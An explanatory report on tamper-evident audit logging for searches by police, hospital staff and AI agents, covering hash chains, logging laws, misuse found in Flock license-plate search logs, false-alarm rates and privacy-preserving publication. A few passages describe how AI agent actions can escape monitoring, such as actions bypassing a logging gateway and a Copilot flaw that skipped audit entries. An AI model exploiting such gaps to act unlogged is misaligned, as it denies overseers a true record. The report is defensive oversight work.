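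Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash chain by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries in ten places. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the final entry because no later hash depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 made those changes detectable. An operator could still keep two complete logs and show different ones to different people. Detecting this required an outside copy of the batch hashes, which the researchers put on a public blockchain at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries.

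A benefits office probably doesn't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a blockchain is worth using when organizations in a dispute haven't agreed on anyone to trust. The rest of the system typically adds 48 microseconds per log entry, and each entry takes up 512 bytes. For a million reads a day, that comes to less than a minute of computing and about half a gigabyte of storage daily.

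A hash chain can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw that had let its Copilot assistant summarize files without the usual entry in the audit log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder misses any action that bypasses the gateway. A simple safeguard is to compare two independent logs. If the database answered 1,204 requests from the agent's account and the gateway recorded 1,190, then 14 requests bypassed the gateway.

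Flock's logs show why outsiders might want proof that logs haven't been altered. The company says nobody can change them. But in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, a post on a site that campaigns against Flock, van Pelt compared repeated downloads of the public logs of two police departments, West Des Moines and Johnston. Between downloads, an equal number of new entries replaced roughly 3 to 8 percent of those for the same days. For example, two searches listed at 8:37 and 9:00 p.m. on March 4, 2026, were replaced by two listed at 8:26 and 9:39.

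Van Pelt points out that the public page may draw on several copies of a database that don't quite match, so the differences don't prove that anyone tampered with the logs. Still, a reviewer checking whether an officer searched after a shift ended could get different answers on different days. With a published hash chain, anyone could tell which version was the original.

### What the law requires

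The main logging laws differ most on whether the log has to give a reason for each search.

| Rule | What the log must show | A reason for each search? | How often someone must review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health) | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information, with no list of facts | No | Regularly |
| FBI's CJIS policy (US police) | What happened, when, where, from what source, with what result, and who was involved | Not in the general logging rules | Weekly |
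| Article 25 of the EU police data directive | Collecting, reading, changing, disclosing, combining and erasing data | Yes, for reading and disclosing | No fixed interval |
| UK police rules after a 2025 change | Much the same as the EU directive | No | No fixed interval |

HIPAA leaves nearly all the details of audit logging to the hospital. A federal certification criterion for records software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires logging to be on by default, entries that the software can't change or delete, and a way to detect alterations. ONC cut many of its certification criteria in October 2026, so a hospital is safer if it also writes these requirements into its software contract.

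The CJIS policy's weekly log review, like its other deadlines, suits people better than agents. An agent running one search a second would make about 600,000 searches between reviews. The California Department of Justice lists no changes to the logging rules in version 6.1, but that version links officers' training to the section on reviewing logs. This may deter some misuse, since officers will learn that someone checks the logs.

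Article 25 suits agents better than the American rules do, because it covers combining data as well as reading it. If an agent joins wage records with a list of addresses, two separate "read" entries wouldn't make that obvious. Under the directive, the log must also make it possible to establish the justification for a search and, as far as possible, who made it.

#### Britain drops the reason

British police also had to log a justification for their queries until Parliament removed that requirement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The log must still show the date, the time and, as far as possible, who made the query. The government argued that an officer who misuses a database is unlikely to type the true reason. It also estimated that dropping the requirement would save 1.5 million hours of police time a year, worth about £42.8 million. That is about ten hours a year for each of roughly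 150,000 officers.

Critics replied that the change would make police less accountable. They have a good case, because a false reason can be useful evidence. In Shively, officials could check the officer's claim about a narcotics investigation. An officer who doesn't have to give a reason can invent one later, when he knows what investigators have found.

The argument that recording a case number takes officers' time is weaker for agents, because the software can copy the number from the work list into every log entry.

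### What Flock's search logs revealed

Flock's logs are a large real-world test of having users type reasons for their searches. The ACLU of Oregon explains that police departments that share camera data can see one another's searches and stated reasons. One department's log can therefore cover searches from across the country. Journalists and campaigners have obtained many of these logs through public records requests.

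EFF analyzed more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds concerned political protests. A related analysis found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a crime. One Texas search with the note "had an abortion, search for female" covered 83,345 cameras.

Other entries were more mundane. According to a later EFF analysis, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether students lived in the district, over half of all their searches. Officers elsewhere looked up drivers because of noise complaints or job applications.

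The public learned about these searches only because the officers described them frankly, and many others didn't. Dave Maass of EFF told the Wisconsin Examiner about a nationwide log of 11.4 million searches over six months (*Waukesha Sheriff’s Flock Cameras Raise Questions*, 2025). The only reason given for about 14.5 percent of them, or some 1.65 million, was "investigation", and for another 22,743 it was just a dot.

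In searches of Flock's license plate reader system, sheriff's staff in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, entered the letter "f" 806 times. The case number column in the released log was blank, so reporters couldn't match any search to a case. The department says its officers document their use of Flock in their reports, but a reader of the log can't confirm this.

A clear reason can also be misleading. A police department in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background." Its chief told EFF that the wording was poor and that the search concerned a possible protective order violation that had come up during a background check.

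Since December 2025, Flock has required officers to choose an offense type from a menu before each search, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. The ACLU (2026) objects that a menu just gives officers a list of acceptable answers, and notes that officers got past an earlier filter by typing "hehehe". Officers can still choose a false offense type, but the menu prevents entries such as "f" and gives a reviewer a specific claim to compare with the case file.

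### Too many alarms

Nobody can read millions of log entries, so agencies use software to flag suspicious ones. When nearly every search is proper, even a good detector can flag more proper searches than improper ones.

A hospital system's staff might read a million records a day, 100 of them improperly. A detector that catches 90 percent of improper reads and wrongly flags 1 percent of proper ones would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. If agents increased the total to 20 million reads a day and improper reads stayed at 100, false alarms would rise to about 200,000.

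| What the detector checks | Number a day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by staff | 1 million | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Reads by staff and agents | 20 million | 90 | About 200,000 | 0.045% |
| Whole tasks of 200 reads | 100,000 | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 840 hours a day in the first row and nearly 17,000 in the second. The second workload would occupy more than 2,000 people full-time. To bring false alarms back down to 10,000, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one proper read in 2,000 instead of one in 100.

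Agents could make misuse easier, so the number of improper reads might rise above 100. But even if it rose to 1,000, the 900 true alarms would be mixed in with about 200,000 false ones.

#### Reviewing whole tasks

The last row of the table shows a better approach, which is to judge everything an agent did for one request together. If an average task involves 200 reads, 20 million reads make up 100,000 tasks. One task in a hundred raises a false alarm, which gives about 1,000 false alarms. Even if each alarm now takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews need about 270 hours a day, which is still a lot of work but roughly a third of the time in the first row.

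The calculation assumes that each improper read belongs to a different task and that the detector is as accurate with tasks as with reads. It might be less accurate with tasks, because one improper read can be hard to spot among 199 proper ones. Fixed checks can help. In the Georgia renewal, software can flag any read of records about a person outside the household of four, no matter how many proper reads surround it.

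Auditors who review whole tasks can also find misuse that single reads don't reveal, such as a search that moves from an officer's former girlfriend to her new partner's home. Bindschaedler and colleagues assess harm by the sequence of actions rather than by each action alone. Auditors can easily group reads by task if each log entry names the task.

#### How many does a detector miss?

Croft reports that Savannah fired six police employees after Flock's Audit Assistance tool flagged their searches, and that DeKalb County suspended eight after an audit. By August 2026, more than a third of Flock's customers had adopted the tool voluntarily, according to Langley, and the company is making it compulsory by the end of the year.

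The ACLU points out that nobody outside the company has evaluated the tool, so it could be catching 95 percent or 5 percent of the officers who misuse the system.

An outside evaluator could test whether the tool catches improper searches by planting some. Officers could track the cars of consenting volunteers as a jealous partner would, entering a believable reason for each search, and the evaluator would count how many searches the tool flagged. An AI agent should run some of the searches, because it may not repeat them the way a human stalker does.

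### Automatic audits of hospital records

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a good explanation of each access to a patient's record and leaves the unexplained ones for a reviewer. It searches the hospital's data for a link between the patient and the person who opened the record, such as "Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave." They tested it on a week of data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients.

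Simple explanations covered 90 percent of accesses. Many of the rest came from nurses, whose names don't appear on appointments. The software therefore inferred which staff belonged to the same team from whose records they opened, and the explained share on the last day rose to more than 94 percent. That would still leave almost 40,000 unexplained accesses on an average day.

The 94 percent figure is also inflated by repeat accesses. These made up most of the total, and the software counted an earlier access by the same person as an explanation. A nurse's second unauthorized look at a record would therefore count as explained. Among first-time accesses, direct links to appointments, visits and documents explained only 11 percent. Adding teams and records of laboratory tests, medicines and scans raised this to 73 percent, but the software then also explained more of the fake accesses that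 the researchers had mixed in.

The fake accesses paired staff and patients at random, but real snoops look up coworkers, relatives and neighbors. The method might well find an "explanation" for looking up a coworker on the same team, so it is better at clearing ordinary work than at proving misuse. An office could use it to confirm the task recorded in an agent's log. If an entry cites renewal 58104, software can check that the renewal exists, was due and belonged to that caseworker.

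*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that researchers rarely test anomaly detectors on real audit logs. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that early work lacked validated measures of success and mostly covered a single provider, which is a problem for records that move between hospitals.

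The evidence on how to respond to a detection is better. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a large medical center who had opened records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night to say it had noticed, and took no action on the other 225 until the trial ended. Over seven months, 4 of the warned employees (2 percent) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40 percent).

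That is a very large effect for an email. The result calls for some caution because one of the researchers works for a company that sells monitoring software, and the paper calls the trial nonrandomized but also says the hospital chose whom to warn at random. The hospital confirmed that every flagged access was a real violation. If it had sent 10,000 mistaken warnings a day, its staff would soon have stopped reading them.

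Embarrassment won't deter an agent, so a warning has to go to the person who gave the agent the task. The token identifies that person because it names both the user and the agent.

### Letting people see who looked

Estonia lets residents check some of these logs themselves. Its data tracker, part of the government's online portal, shows them which public bodies have looked up their data and when. Patients can also see who has opened their health records. Residents who find a search they can't explain can ask the agency about it or complain to the data protection authority.

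A woman who uses the tracker to see who has opened her records may notice suspicious access that no automated detector could. For example, she may recognize the name of her former husband's new girlfriend in an entry that otherwise shows only a clerk opening a file during working hours. But the tracker helps only people who check it, it covers only databases that have joined it, and agencies can hide searches that would reveal a criminal investigation.

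Most patients wouldn't recognize the names of nurses and radiologists who properly opened their records. Fabbri and LeFevre designed their explanations partly so that a patient could click on a name and read that "Radiologist Ron" had reviewed her X-ray for her own doctor. In 2011 the US health department proposed giving patients a report that named everyone who had opened their electronic records. Hospitals objected to the burden, and the department never adopted the plan.

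An agent's log would need to be condensed before anyone could use it. Instead of 200 lines, the father in the Georgia household might see one: "On October 14, your caseworker used an AI agent to check your income for your renewal." He could open it to see which months of wages the agent read. The office would have to show each adult only the searches of their own data, because a violent partner could learn from a shared log that someone had asked for help.

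Pattern searches are harder to report. If a police agent looks for every vehicle that stopped at three shops, the query contains no names but may return 800 vehicles. A log that records only the query will not show who owns them.

### When the log itself leaks

A log of searches shows whom the police suspect, which patients have attracted attention and which families are under review for fraud. Several police departments released Flock logs without blacking out the license plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Van Pelt's website HaveIBeenFlocked made the logs searchable and says it has data on more than 2.3 million plates. The releases also revealed other departments' active investigations.

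The reaction made the logs less useful. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that Flock Safety removed officers' names, plates and search filters from the logs it gives to police agencies. Flock also lets agencies leave the reason and case number out of the logs they export for public oversight. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence center in the Houston area advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. Hiding plates and officers' names protects drivers, but it also protects an officer who is stalking one of them.

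A better approach would be to keep a full log for an independent auditor and publish a version that replaces each license plate with a code. If the same plate always gets the same code, the public can see that one officer searched for one car 241 times without learning whose car it was. The codes have to depend on a secret key, because there are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, and a computer could run all of them through an ordinary hash function and match the results to the published codes. The public version should also round the times, since someone who knows where a driver was at 8:37 might recognize the search.

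Encryption can limit what an auditor sees. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the details of each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three searches can get three keys and read only those entries. This works only if everyone cooperates, because if a court orders the agency to hand over the key for a whole batch, every entry in it becomes readable.

Agencies also have to delete old details without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decision to allow or refuse each request, so an auditor can still verify the chain. An addiction clinic should also erase the patient's name, because an entry that shows whose file someone opened would still be sensitive.
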